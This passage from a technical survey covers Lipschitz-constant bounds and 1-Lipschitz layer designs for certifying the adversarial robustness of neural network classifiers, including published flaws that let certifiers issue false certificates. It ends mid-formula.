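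Ordinary LipSDP fails on much smaller networks. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, with 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute time limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers (2,400 neurons) and LipSDP-Layer at 50 (4,000 neurons). In the convolutional tests by Pauli and colleagues, LipSDP ran out of memory on every network except the smallest, which had two layers with eight channels each.

The faster methods therefore gain speed mainly by giving up the joint choice of weights. On MNIST classifiers with three layers and up to 400 neurons per layer, this made little difference, and all the methods that finished gave similar bounds. The effect is harder to judge for very deep networks, because the more precise methods do not finish and so provide no comparison. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, still describe the rapid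 growth in computation with the total number of neurons as the main limitation of the full semidefinite conditions in feedback analysis.

Joint semidefinite bounds are therefore practical for networks with thousands of neurons, and greedy bounds for networks with tens of thousands if the layers are fully connected. Large image classifiers are still too large for the joint methods. Size is also an obstacle for transformers, and the slope inequality does not describe standard attention, which multiplies its inputs together instead of applying a fixed function to each entry.

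## Controlling spectral norms during training

For an ordinary image classifier, even the best available bounds on the Lipschitz constant are usually too large to certify a useful radius. Researchers therefore try to keep the constant small during training. Training updates the weights many thousands of times, so any calculation repeated at each update must be fast. For this reason, most methods use the product bound and control the spectral norm of each layer.

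### Power iteration

The standard way to estimate the spectral norm of a matrix W is power iteration. Start with a random vector u of length 1 and repeat two steps:

1. Compute v = Wu and divide it by its length.
2. Compute Wᵀv, divide it by its length, and use the result as the new u.

After each round, |Wu| estimates ‖W‖. Before rescaling, a round multiplies u's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The component along the most amplified direction grows fastest, so u gradually turns towards that direction.

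The matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) has norm 2. If power iteration starts in the unlucky direction (0.01, 1), its first six estimates of the norm are 1.000, 1.002, 1.037, 1.368, 1.898 and 1.993. All six are below 2. The estimates are never too high, because each is |Wu| for some u of length 1, which cannot exceed ‖W‖. A start exactly along (0, 1) would give 1 at every step, but a random start almost never lies in that direction.

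Power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) tested it on random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices, where it needed between 90 and about 5,000 rounds to reach full numerical precision. During training, the weights change little from one step to the next, so the previous u is a good starting point, and many programs run only one round per step.

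### The norm of a convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, the kernel, along its input. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) doubles each value and subtracts its two neighbours. With circular padding, which treats the two ends of the signal as neighbours, this is a linear filter that acts in the same way at every position. It multiplies a sinusoid of frequency ω by the frequency response

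2 − e^(jω) − e^(−jω) = 2 − 2 cos ω.

The peak is 4, at ω = π, where the input alternates between 1 and −1. At a position with value 1, the output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. By Parseval's theorem, no other input has a larger ratio of output to input, so the layer's spectral norm is 4. This is the filter's H-infinity norm, with position taking the place of time. (The filter looks one position ahead, but shifting its output by one position would make it causal without changing any norm.)

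An image has two directions and usually several channels, such as red, green and blue. The response at each frequency is a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. For an image of n by n pixels, the layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among n² such matrices, just as the H-infinity norm is the largest singular value over all frequencies. Sedghi, Gupta and Long published an exact method based on this fact in 2019, but it is slow. When Delattre and colleagues used it to train an 18-layer network, one pass through the training data took 6,750 seconds, compared with 11 seconds without norm control.

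Many networks pad the image with zeros instead. The peak over all real frequencies is still an upper bound on the norm, and often a close one. For the filter (−1, 2, −1) acting on 32 values with zero padding, the norm is 3.991 and the bound is 4.

Early training methods replaced the layer's norm with one that took less computation: the norm of a matrix holding the kernel's weights, with one row per output channel. For (−1, 2, −1), this matrix has a single row, with Euclidean length √6, or about 2.45. This number measures the kernel's response to a single patch of three values. But neighbouring patches overlap, so one input value contributes to several outputs. After the kernel is divided by 2.45, the layer's norm is still 4/2.45 ≈ 1.63, so the layer is not 1-Lipschitz. Ten such layers in a row amplify the alternating signal by a factor of about 135.

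The reshaped kernel can still provide a valid bound if we correct for the overlaps. Each value belongs to three patches, so the patches together have three times the energy of the input, and the true norm is at most √3 × 2.45 = 4.24. For a 3-by-3 kernel, each pixel belongs to nine patches and the correction factor is 3. Small errors like this multiply with depth. For a 152-layer network, Delattre and colleagues computed a bound from reshaped kernels that averaged about 84,000 times their reference value, while a bound from the frequency response was 1.92 times the reference.

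### Penalties on the weights

The simplest way to discourage large norms is to add them to the quantity that training minimises. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, minimise

loss + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_k‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of ½‖W‖² is ‖W‖vuᵀ, where u and v are the vectors from power iteration. One round per training step was accurate enough in their experiments. The penalty acts only on the direction that a layer amplifies most, whereas the more common weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights, shrinks every direction.

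The spectral penalty was meant to improve accuracy on new data, not to provide robustness certificates. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 40-layer network trained in batches of 4,096 images reached 69.7% accuracy with the penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. In batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better than the spectral penalty.

A penalty encourages small norms but does not limit them. Suppose a layer has a single weight w and the loss alone is ½(w − 3)². With λ = 0.01, training settles at w = 3/1.01 = 2.97, almost as large as the value of 3 it would reach without the penalty. The final network can still have valid certificates, because we can compute an upper bound on its norms after training. The penalty affects only the size of that bound.

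Parseval networks, also from 2017, push all singular values of a layer towards 1. As Brau and colleagues describe the method, it adds the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I, and such a matrix preserves the length of every vector. With β and the learning rate both equal to ½, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999 in four steps. This is a known algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix, due to Björck and Bowie.

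Running the algorithm to convergence after every weight update would take too long, so training includes only a few steps of it. The weights are therefore only approximately orthogonal, and minimizing the loss keeps moving them away from orthogonality. If ‖WᵀW − I‖_F is 0.1, a layer's norm can be as large as √1.1, or 1.049, and the product bound for 50 such layers is 10.8.

### Spectral normalisation

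Spectral normalisation sets the norm to 1 directly, by using W/‖W‖ in place of W whenever the network runs. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, designed it for training a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which tries to distinguish them from real ones. If the discriminator separates real and generated images perfectly, its output may stop responding to small changes in an image, leaving the generator no gradient to learn from. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant helps prevent this.

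An earlier method penalised the discriminator's slope at points between real and generated images, which has no direct effect elsewhere. Spectral normalisation limits the slope at every input. It sets each layer's largest singular value to 1 and lets the others take any value up to 1, so the discriminator can use many features of an image at once. By contrast, if a layer's squared singular values must sum to 2, the layer can amplify one direction by √2 only if all its other singular values are zero.

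With exact norms, spectral normalisation would guarantee a product bound of 1 for a network with 1-Lipschitz activations. The 2018 version does not, because it estimates norms by power iteration, which gives values that are too low until it converges, and because it uses the reshaped kernel. Brau and colleagues describe the method as if it used the norm of the convolution itself, but Miyato and colleagues state that they treated the kernel as a matrix, and note that the true norm differs by a factor that depends on stride and padding. This factor matters little for training a generator, but the (−1, 2, −1) example shows that it matters a great deal for a certificate.

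### Adding the radius to the loss

Small norms alone are not enough, because the certified radius also depends on the margin. Two later methods therefore train for the radius itself.

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced in 2018, subtracts √2Lε from the correct class's score before computing the loss, where ε is the desired radius and L is the current bound on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the correct class scores 5, the only other class scores 3, and ε = 0.5. If L = 4, the subtraction is 2.83 and the correct class's score falls to 2.17. This is below 3, so the image counts as misclassified, and the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.13 to 1.19. Training can reduce the loss by widening the margin or lowering L. At L = 2, the adjusted score is 3.59, which is above the other class's score of 3.

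GloRo, short for globally robust networks, came from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson in 2021. It gives the classifier an extra class that means "not certified". If y is the class with the highest score F_y, the extra class has the score

max over j ≠ y of (F_j(x) + εL_j),

where L_j is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference F_y − F_j. This is the highest score that any rival could have if the whole possible change in the difference went in its favour. The prediction is certified at radius ε exactly when the extra class loses. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, constants of 4 and 15 for the two rivals, and ε = 0.3, the candidates are 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 and 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The extra class wins because of the third class, even though the second is closer to the top. Training then uses ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, which is never the correct answer.

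Both methods encourage large radii but do not guarantee one for any particular image. When the trained classifier does certify a prediction, the certificate is guaranteed to hold, provided that L or L_j is a true upper bound. The original GloRo program estimated these constants by power iteration.

### Training under semidefinite constraints

The product bound can be many times too large, so training under it may rule out networks whose true Lipschitz constant is acceptable. LipSDP would rule out fewer, but it is much harder to use in training because its condition is a linear matrix inequality only while the network weights W are fixed. During training, W and the neuron weights T both vary, and the condition contains their product.

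Pauli and colleagues, who found the error in LipSDP-Network, trained networks under the LipSDP condition with T fixed. A network with one hidden neuron shows what this costs. Let b be its input weight and a its output weight. The LipSDP condition for a bound of L is

a² + (t/L)²b² ≤ 2t,

where t is the neuron weight. For L = 1 and t = 1, this is the disc a² + b² ≤ 2. It contains a = b = 1 but not a = 2, b = 0.5, although the product ab is 1 in both cases. With t = 4, the second pair satisfies the condition and the first does not. Each fixed t therefore admits only some of the permissible networks. ul Abdeen and colleagues point out that choosing T usually means training an ordinary network first and solving LipSDP for it.

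Any weights that satisfy the inequality have a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of L. Whether training ends at such weights depends on how it enforces the inequality. A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. A barrier, such as the negative logarithm of the determinant of a matrix that must remain positive definite, grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the permitted set. If training starts inside the set and rejects any step that would leave it, the bound holds throughout training.

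Lip-Loop, a 2025 method by ul Abdeen and colleagues, also lets T vary. It splits each activation into a known linear part with the average slope and a remainder, as engineers do with an uncertain feedback before they apply the small-gain theorem. This change and a further substitution make the condition linear in the new unknowns. Training alternates between gradient steps on the original weights and a semidefinite program for the transformed ones, with a term that pulls the two sets together. The relation between the two sets is not convex, so convergence is not guaranteed. Because the algorithm stops when they agree within a tolerance, a strict guarantee would need a final check of the actual weights. The time for the semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

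A second method for larger networks, RS-LMI, imposes a separate inequality on each layer, τI − WᵀW ⪰ 0, and tests it in random low-dimensional subspaces. The smallest τ that satisfies the full inequality is ‖W‖², so the resulting bound for the network is again the product bound, without LipSDP's gain in precision. A matrix can also satisfy the inequality in a random subspace and violate it elsewhere, so the subspace test can guide training but cannot replace an upper bound on the full norm.

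### Making the product bound tighter

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the product bound and changes the network to tighten it. Two of its authors had earlier developed ECLipsE, a semidefinite alternative to the product bound.

Part of the product bound's looseness comes from how a network distributes its weights. ReLU satisfies max(0, cx) = c·max(0, x) for positive c, so multiplying a neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 does not change the function, but it can change the bound. If the first layer multiplies two inputs by 10 and 1, and the second multiplies the results by 0.1 and 1, the bound is 10 × 1 = 10. Rescaling the first neuron turns both matrices into the identity and lowers the bound to 1. On an MNIST network with three layers, searching for the best rescaling lowered the product bound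 from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE reached 17.88 in almost five minutes, so rescaling achieved slightly more than half of ECLipsE's reduction.

Biases can also make the product bound loose. The neurons sin(x) and sin(x + π) always sum to 0, so the true constant of their sum is 0, but the product bound is 2. Slope restrictions do not help, because they contain no information about biases. Kuang and colleagues remove the biases and replace each activation with the pair (cos x, sin x). Since sin(x + b) = sin b cos x + cos b sin x, the output weights can account for the biases. The sum of the two neurons then has output weights of zero, so the product bound is also 0. The pair also has no flat regions, because the squares of its slopes, −sin x and cos x, always add to 1. A small change in x therefore always produces an equally large change in the pair.

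They trained such networks under fixed limits on the product bound and compared them with four established designs for Lipschitz-bounded layers. Their networks had a lower cross-entropy loss at most of the limits tested. They also had the lowest error at every level of compression in a second task, which was to compress and reconstruct images. This is good evidence that the product bound can be a useful constraint during training, even though it is loose for arbitrary networks. The limit is a guaranteed bound on the network's Lipschitz constant if the norms in the product are true upper bounds.

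### Gram iteration

Power iteration does not meet that requirement. If it underestimates each of ten layers by 2%, the product is 18% too low and every certified radius is 22% too large. Delattre and colleagues proposed an alternative that approaches the norm from above. Set W₀ = W and W_t = W_{t−1}ᵀW_{t−1}. Then

‖W‖ ≤ ‖W_t‖_F^(1/2ᵗ) for every t.

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least the square of the largest. Each round squares all the singular values, which makes the largest dominate the sum, and the root at the end undoes the squaring. For the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, the bounds after zero, one, two and three rounds are 2.236, 2.031, 2.001 and 2.000002. The method needs no random start, and stopping early makes the certified radius too small instead of too large.

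Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 rounds on the random matrices that had required up to 5,000 rounds of power iteration. Each round takes more computation, since it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. For convolutions, the method runs on the small matrices at each frequency, and graphics processors handle these in parallel.

Delattre and colleagues also used the bound as a penalty that applies only while a layer's norm exceeds 1. In an 18-layer network trained this way on CIFAR-10, all the convolutions had norms very close to 1, whereas some reached 1.1 with a method based on power iteration. One pass through the data took 32 seconds instead of 11.

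### Flaws in a published certifier

A program can contain mistakes even if the formula it implements is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make the published GloRo program issue false certificates.

The most damaging flaw was in the rescaling step of power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing. In a layer with very small weights, the vector can be shorter than this, so each division leaves it too short and the estimated norm comes out too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited the flaw by training an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halving the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. The predictions stayed the same, but the program's estimate of the Lipschitz constants fell sharply.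 The program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Running more rounds of power iteration would not have fixed the problem, because early stopping did not cause it.

The second flaw was in how the program handled ties. When computing the score of the extra class, it was supposed to leave out only the winning class, but it left out every class with the same score as the winner. If all scores were equal, no other class remained, and the program certified the prediction at any radius even though the input lay exactly on a boundary between classes. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for three image classifiers. The third flaw was rounding, which made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for weights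 around 10⁻³⁸.

They then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, rounds every square root upwards, and adds the error from shortening long fractions to the bound. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it gave a certified robust accuracy of 95.40% at radius 0.3, only 0.01 percentage points below the figure from the GloRo program, so ensuring soundness barely reduced precision. Computing the norms took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

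### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof assumes that the network itself computes with exact numbers, but real networks round after every operation. Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this rounding can also produce false certificates. For normally trained networks, a search found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none for test images at the usual radii.

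An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled its effect with biases in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the scores hardly change, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz bound. But in 32-bit floating point, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding distorts the small differences that decide the class. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of them at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, a search found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

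Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this, because a network computed with rounding is not a Lipschitz function. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still give outputs a fixed distance apart. Murray therefore keeps L, the exact network's Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two scores, and requires the margin to exceed Lε plus a separate bound on the rounding error. This error bound covers the input and every point within ε of it. A refinement runs the network once in 64-bit arithmetic to measure some of the error instead of assuming the worst case. The following table shows the resulting certified robust accuracy.

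| Data and radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are long vectors, which raises the bound on the rounding error, and its radius is small, which lowers the margin needed for the perturbation. A network of the same design for handwritten characters, with shorter inputs and a radius of 0.3, lost less than one percentage point. Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on its rounding error, which cuts the time to calculate the CIFAR-10 norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

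## Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

Penalties and spectral normalisation correct weights that training has pushed past the limit. A layer can instead compute its weights from free parameters θ with a formula W = Φ(θ) that satisfies ‖W‖ ≤ 1 for every θ. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix that rotates the plane by an angle θ never changes the length of a vector, so gradient descent can change θ freely without breaking the bound. Brau and colleagues note that a program can compute Φ(θ) once after training and store the result, so most of these layers then run as fast as ordinary ones.

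If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product bound is 1 and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

### Why orthogonal matrices suit the product bound

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which means that |Wx| = |x| for every x. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a chain of orthogonal linear layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth, and the product bound is exact.

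The product bound can be loose even when every layer has spectral norm 1. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both have norm 1, but their product shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length. The bound for the pair is therefore ten times too large, and a certified radius based on it is ten times too small. Ten such pairs in a row shrink every signal, and every gradient used in training, by a factor of 10¹⁰.

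ReLU can reduce the Lipschitz constant of a network with orthogonal layers below 1, because it sets negative entries to zero. MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs, only reorders them, so its Jacobian is orthogonal. A network of square orthogonal layers and MaxMin activations therefore has an orthogonal Jacobian wherever it is differentiable. The output layer usually has fewer outputs than inputs, but if its rows are orthonormal, the whole network still has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

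### Maps onto the orthogonal matrices

Two of the standard maps start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix θ gives one, as A = θ − θᵀ. The Cayley transform is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse of I + A always exists because xᵀAx = 0 for a skew-symmetric A, so (I + A)x = 0 would imply |x|² = 0. Transposing W swaps A and −A, which gives Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), and because the factors commute, WᵀW = I. If A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. Replacing 0.5 with a larger number a gives a rotation by 2·arctan(a), which approaches 180 degrees as a grows but never reaches it. In general, as Luo and colleagues point out, the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue.

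The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. In the plane it rotates by a radians, so it does reach 180 degrees. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), which Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, applies this series to convolutions but can use only finitely many terms. With a = 1, stopping after A²/2 lengthens every vector by 12%. After twelve terms the error is below one part in a hundred million. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) reports that SOC uses five terms during training and twelve afterwards.

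Block reflectors need no series. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, take a free matrix V with fewer columns than rows and compute

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

A block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer uses the weight matrix W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is learned. W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves length. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix. For example, it can't rotate the plane by 90 degrees, though two reflections in a row can. If V were square and invertible, W would always be −I, so training V would not change it.

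All these maps extend to convolutions through the frequency response, which for circular padding consists of one matrix per frequency. If each matrix is unitary (the complex equivalent of orthogonal), the convolution preserves length by Parseval's theorem. A Cayley or BRO layer therefore applies its formula separately at each frequency.

### Almost-orthogonal rescaling

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid matrix inverses and infinite series. Their layer, AOL, takes a free matrix P and rescales its columns. It uses PD, where D is diagonal with entries

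Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The entry of PᵀP in row i and column j is the dot product of columns i and j of P, so D shrinks a column more if it is long or overlaps with the others. To see that the norm of PD is at most 1, let T be the diagonal matrix of the sums in brackets. In each row of T − PᵀP, the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, a symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues. Therefore PᵀP ⪯ T, and

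|PDx|² ≤ xᵀDTDx = |x|².

If the columns of P are at right angles to each other, D scales each to length 1 and the result is orthogonal. Otherwise the rescaling can leave the norm of PD below the permitted 1. For three columns of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, each sum is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, and the norm of PD is 0.87. Columns closer to right angles therefore work better when a network needs its full gain, and Prach and Lampert found that training produces nearly orthogonal weights.

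### Updates that stay on the orthogonal matrices

Manifold optimisation keeps the weights themselves as the trainable quantities and changes the update rule. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it in a straight line. Suppose each step is meant to rotate the plane by 0.03 radians. Multiplying by I + A, the straight-line version, lengthens every vector by 0.045%, and after 1,000 steps the excess is 57%. The manifold update is instead

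W ← W exp(A), with A = −(η/2)(Wᵀ∇f − (∇f)ᵀW),

where ∇f is the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate. Here A is skew-symmetric, so W stays orthogonal.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, observe that large networks train with small learning rates, so A is small and a few terms of the series are enough. They use I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, and one or two more terms for norms up to 1. In the example above, this reduces the excess after 1,000 steps to 0.01%. After each pass through the training data, they replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which removes the remaining drift. SOC can't use this shortcut because it takes the exponential of the whole parameter matrix, not just one small update.

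Brau and colleagues know of no update rule that works directly on convolution kernels and keeps them 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt therefore contains no convolutions. It mixes the channels at each pixel with an orthogonal matrix, then shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of the four directions. Without these shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

Hu and colleagues justify the design with the theorem that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. To preserve length, a kernel must have a dot product of zero with every shifted copy of itself. If a small kernel had two or more non-zero entries, some shift would make only the first and last of them overlap, and their product is not zero. The theorem fails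 for kernels as wide as the image, because their shifted copies wrap around. For example, on a row of three pixels, the kernel (1/3, −2/3, −2/3) preserves length. This exception does not affect LipNeXt, whose shifts are 1-Lipschitz in any case.

### A residual layer from the slope inequality

Layers with skip connections can also be 1-Lipschitz, even though the Lipschitz constants of their two branches add up to more than 1. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues introduced the convex potential layer (CPL) in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021). It computes

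h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1. Let the input change by d and the output of σ by q. The slope inequality qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0, with p = Wd, gives |q|² ≤ qᵀWd when summed over the neurons. Then

|d − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀq|² = |d|² − (4/‖W‖²) qᵀWd + (4/‖W‖⁴) |Wᵀq|²
≤ |d|² − (4/‖W‖²) qᵀWd + (4/‖W‖²) |q|²
≤ |d|².

The second line uses |Wᵀq| ≤ ‖W‖|q|, and the third uses the slope inequality.

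With one neuron, W = 1 and no bias, the layer computes x − 2max(0, x) = −|x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With a plus sign, its slope for positive x would be 3. Adding the constants of the two branches also gives 1 + 2 = 3, because the sum ignores the minus sign, just as the small-gain theorem ignores the sign of a feedback. The layer is named after the convex function whose gradient is Wᵀσ(Wx + b), and it takes one step of gradient descent on that function.

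CPL still requires the spectral norm of W. Implementations estimate it by power iteration, but a strict certificate requires an upper bound, such as the one Gram iteration provides.

### Layers from the LipSDP inequality

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive CPL and several other layers from the condition behind LipSDP. Instead of searching numerically for neuron weights, as LipSDP does for a finished network, they fix the bound at 1 and look for formulas that produce a layer together with its proof. For a layer of the form Hx + Gσ(Pᵀx + b), the condition is

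|Hd + Gq|² − |d|² + 2 Σ λᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0 for all d and q,

where p = Pᵀd and the λᵢ are non-negative neuron weights. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of these weights.

With a skip connection, H = I and the two |d|² terms cancel. The only remaining terms that contain d are 2dᵀ(G + PΛ)q, which can be made arbitrarily large by choosing d, unless G = −PΛ. Writing T = 2Λ⁻¹ then reduces the condition to PᵀP ⪯ T, and the layer becomes

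x − 2PT⁻¹σ(Pᵀx + b).

The AOL proof showed that the same inequality also makes the linear layer PT^(−1/2)x + b 1-Lipschitz. Each choice of T therefore gives two layers:

| Choice of T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖P‖²I | Spectral normalisation | CPL, with P = Wᵀ |
| I, with PᵀP = I | Orthogonal layer | x − 2Pσ(Pᵀx + b) |
| Row sums of \|PᵀP\| | AOL | SLL with equal scales |
| Weighted row sums of \|PᵀP\| | Generalised AOL | SLL |

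The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) gives each neuron a trainable positive scale sᵢ and sets Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ sⱼ/sᵢ. For the matrix P with rows (5, 4) and (3, 2), equal scales make the diagonal entries of T 60 and 46. Scales in the ratio 0.794 to 0.608 make both entries 53.9, the square of P's spectral norm, and SLL then coincides with CPL.

The first SLL results were wrong because of a constant in the code. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁶ to sᵢ in the denominator but not to sⱼ in the numerator. If all the scales shrink to 10⁻⁶, the added constant halves T and doubles the residual step, and a layer with a single neuron can have a slope of −3. Kai Hu and colleagues found the error, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected results. For their largest CIFAR-10 network, certified robust accuracy at radius 1 fell from 27.3% to 20.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at 73.3%.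 The flaw closely resembles the one that Tobler and colleagues later found in GloRo's power iteration.

The sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023, comes from the case without a skip connection. With H = 0, the worst d for a given q is PΛq, and the condition becomes

|Gq|² + |PΛq|² ≤ 2qᵀΛq for all q.

To satisfy it with equality, take two matrices A and B with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I and a diagonal matrix Ψ with positive entries. Then set Λ = Ψ², G = √2AᵀΨ and Pᵀ = √2Ψ⁻¹B. The left side becomes 2qᵀΨ(AAᵀ + BBᵀ)Ψq = 2qᵀΛq, as required. The layer is

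√2AᵀΨ σ(√2Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

A version of the Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters. Ψ is also trainable, which removes the restriction that Pauli and colleagues imposed by fixing the neuron weights when they trained under the LipSDP condition. In a one-neuron sandwich layer with A = B = 1/√2, the input weight is 1/Ψ and the output weight is Ψ, so training can move these weights from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 2 by changing Ψ from 1 to 2.

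### Cost in time and memory

Prach and colleagues worked out how the computation and memory of seven of these methods grow with layer size. The figures below come from their formulas for one convolutional layer with 256 channels, 3-by-3 kernels and 16-by-16 images, in training batches of 256. They are rough because the formulas keep only the leading terms. LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) by a Newton iteration at each frequency.

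| Layer | Operations on images (billions) | Operations on weights (billions) | Stored values (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 39 | 0 | 17 |
| AOL | 39 | 1.4 | 20 |
| CPL | 77 | 0.2 | 51 |
| SLL | 77 | 1.4 | 53 |
| Cayley | 4 | 4 | 67 |
| SOC, 5 terms | 193 | Under 0.1 | 84 |
| LOT, 10 iterations | 4 | 172 | 721 |

AOL's computation is the closest to that of an ordinary convolution. SOC spends most of its computation on the images, because it applies a convolution once per term of the series. These results can't be stored and reused after training, so SOC is slow at inference as well as in training. Cayley and LOT process the images quickly in the frequency domain but have to orthogonalise one matrix per frequency. Doubling the image's width and height therefore quadruples their computation on the weights, while for AOL and SLL it stays the same.

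BRO also works in the frequency domain, but its low-rank V takes less memory. Lai and colleagues put different layers into the same network design, which normally has 12 main layers. The full-depth network fitted in memory with BRO, but they had to cut it to six layers with Cayley and two with LOT. They also found that LOT's Newton iteration failed to produce orthogonal layers from a standard random initialisation.

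In this design, the type of layer mainly affected time and memory, and the accuracies were close. On CIFAR-10, with extra training images from a generative model, certified robust accuracy at radius 0.141 ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. Ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their norms reached 78.1%.

### Losses that shape the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, so the loss has to reward larger ones. Prach and Lampert subtract an offset m from the correct class's score, as Lipschitz-margin training does, and also divide all the scores by a temperature t before computing the cross-entropy. The temperature matters because a 1-Lipschitz network can't raise its predicted probabilities by scaling up its scores. With two classes, if the correct class leads by 1 after the offset, its probability is 73% at t = 1 but 98% at t = 0.25. At a low temperature,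 the loss is therefore nearly zero soon after the margin exceeds m, while at a high one it still falls noticeably as the margin grows. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve robustness at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

Another method subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss, which rewards a larger margin without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that this suits 1-Lipschitz networks badly. They prove that a class of functions with a small Lipschitz constant can't achieve large margins on all of a large and varied data set, so effort spent on images with comfortable margins comes at the expense of the others. Their logit-annealing loss is

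−T(1 − p)^β log p,

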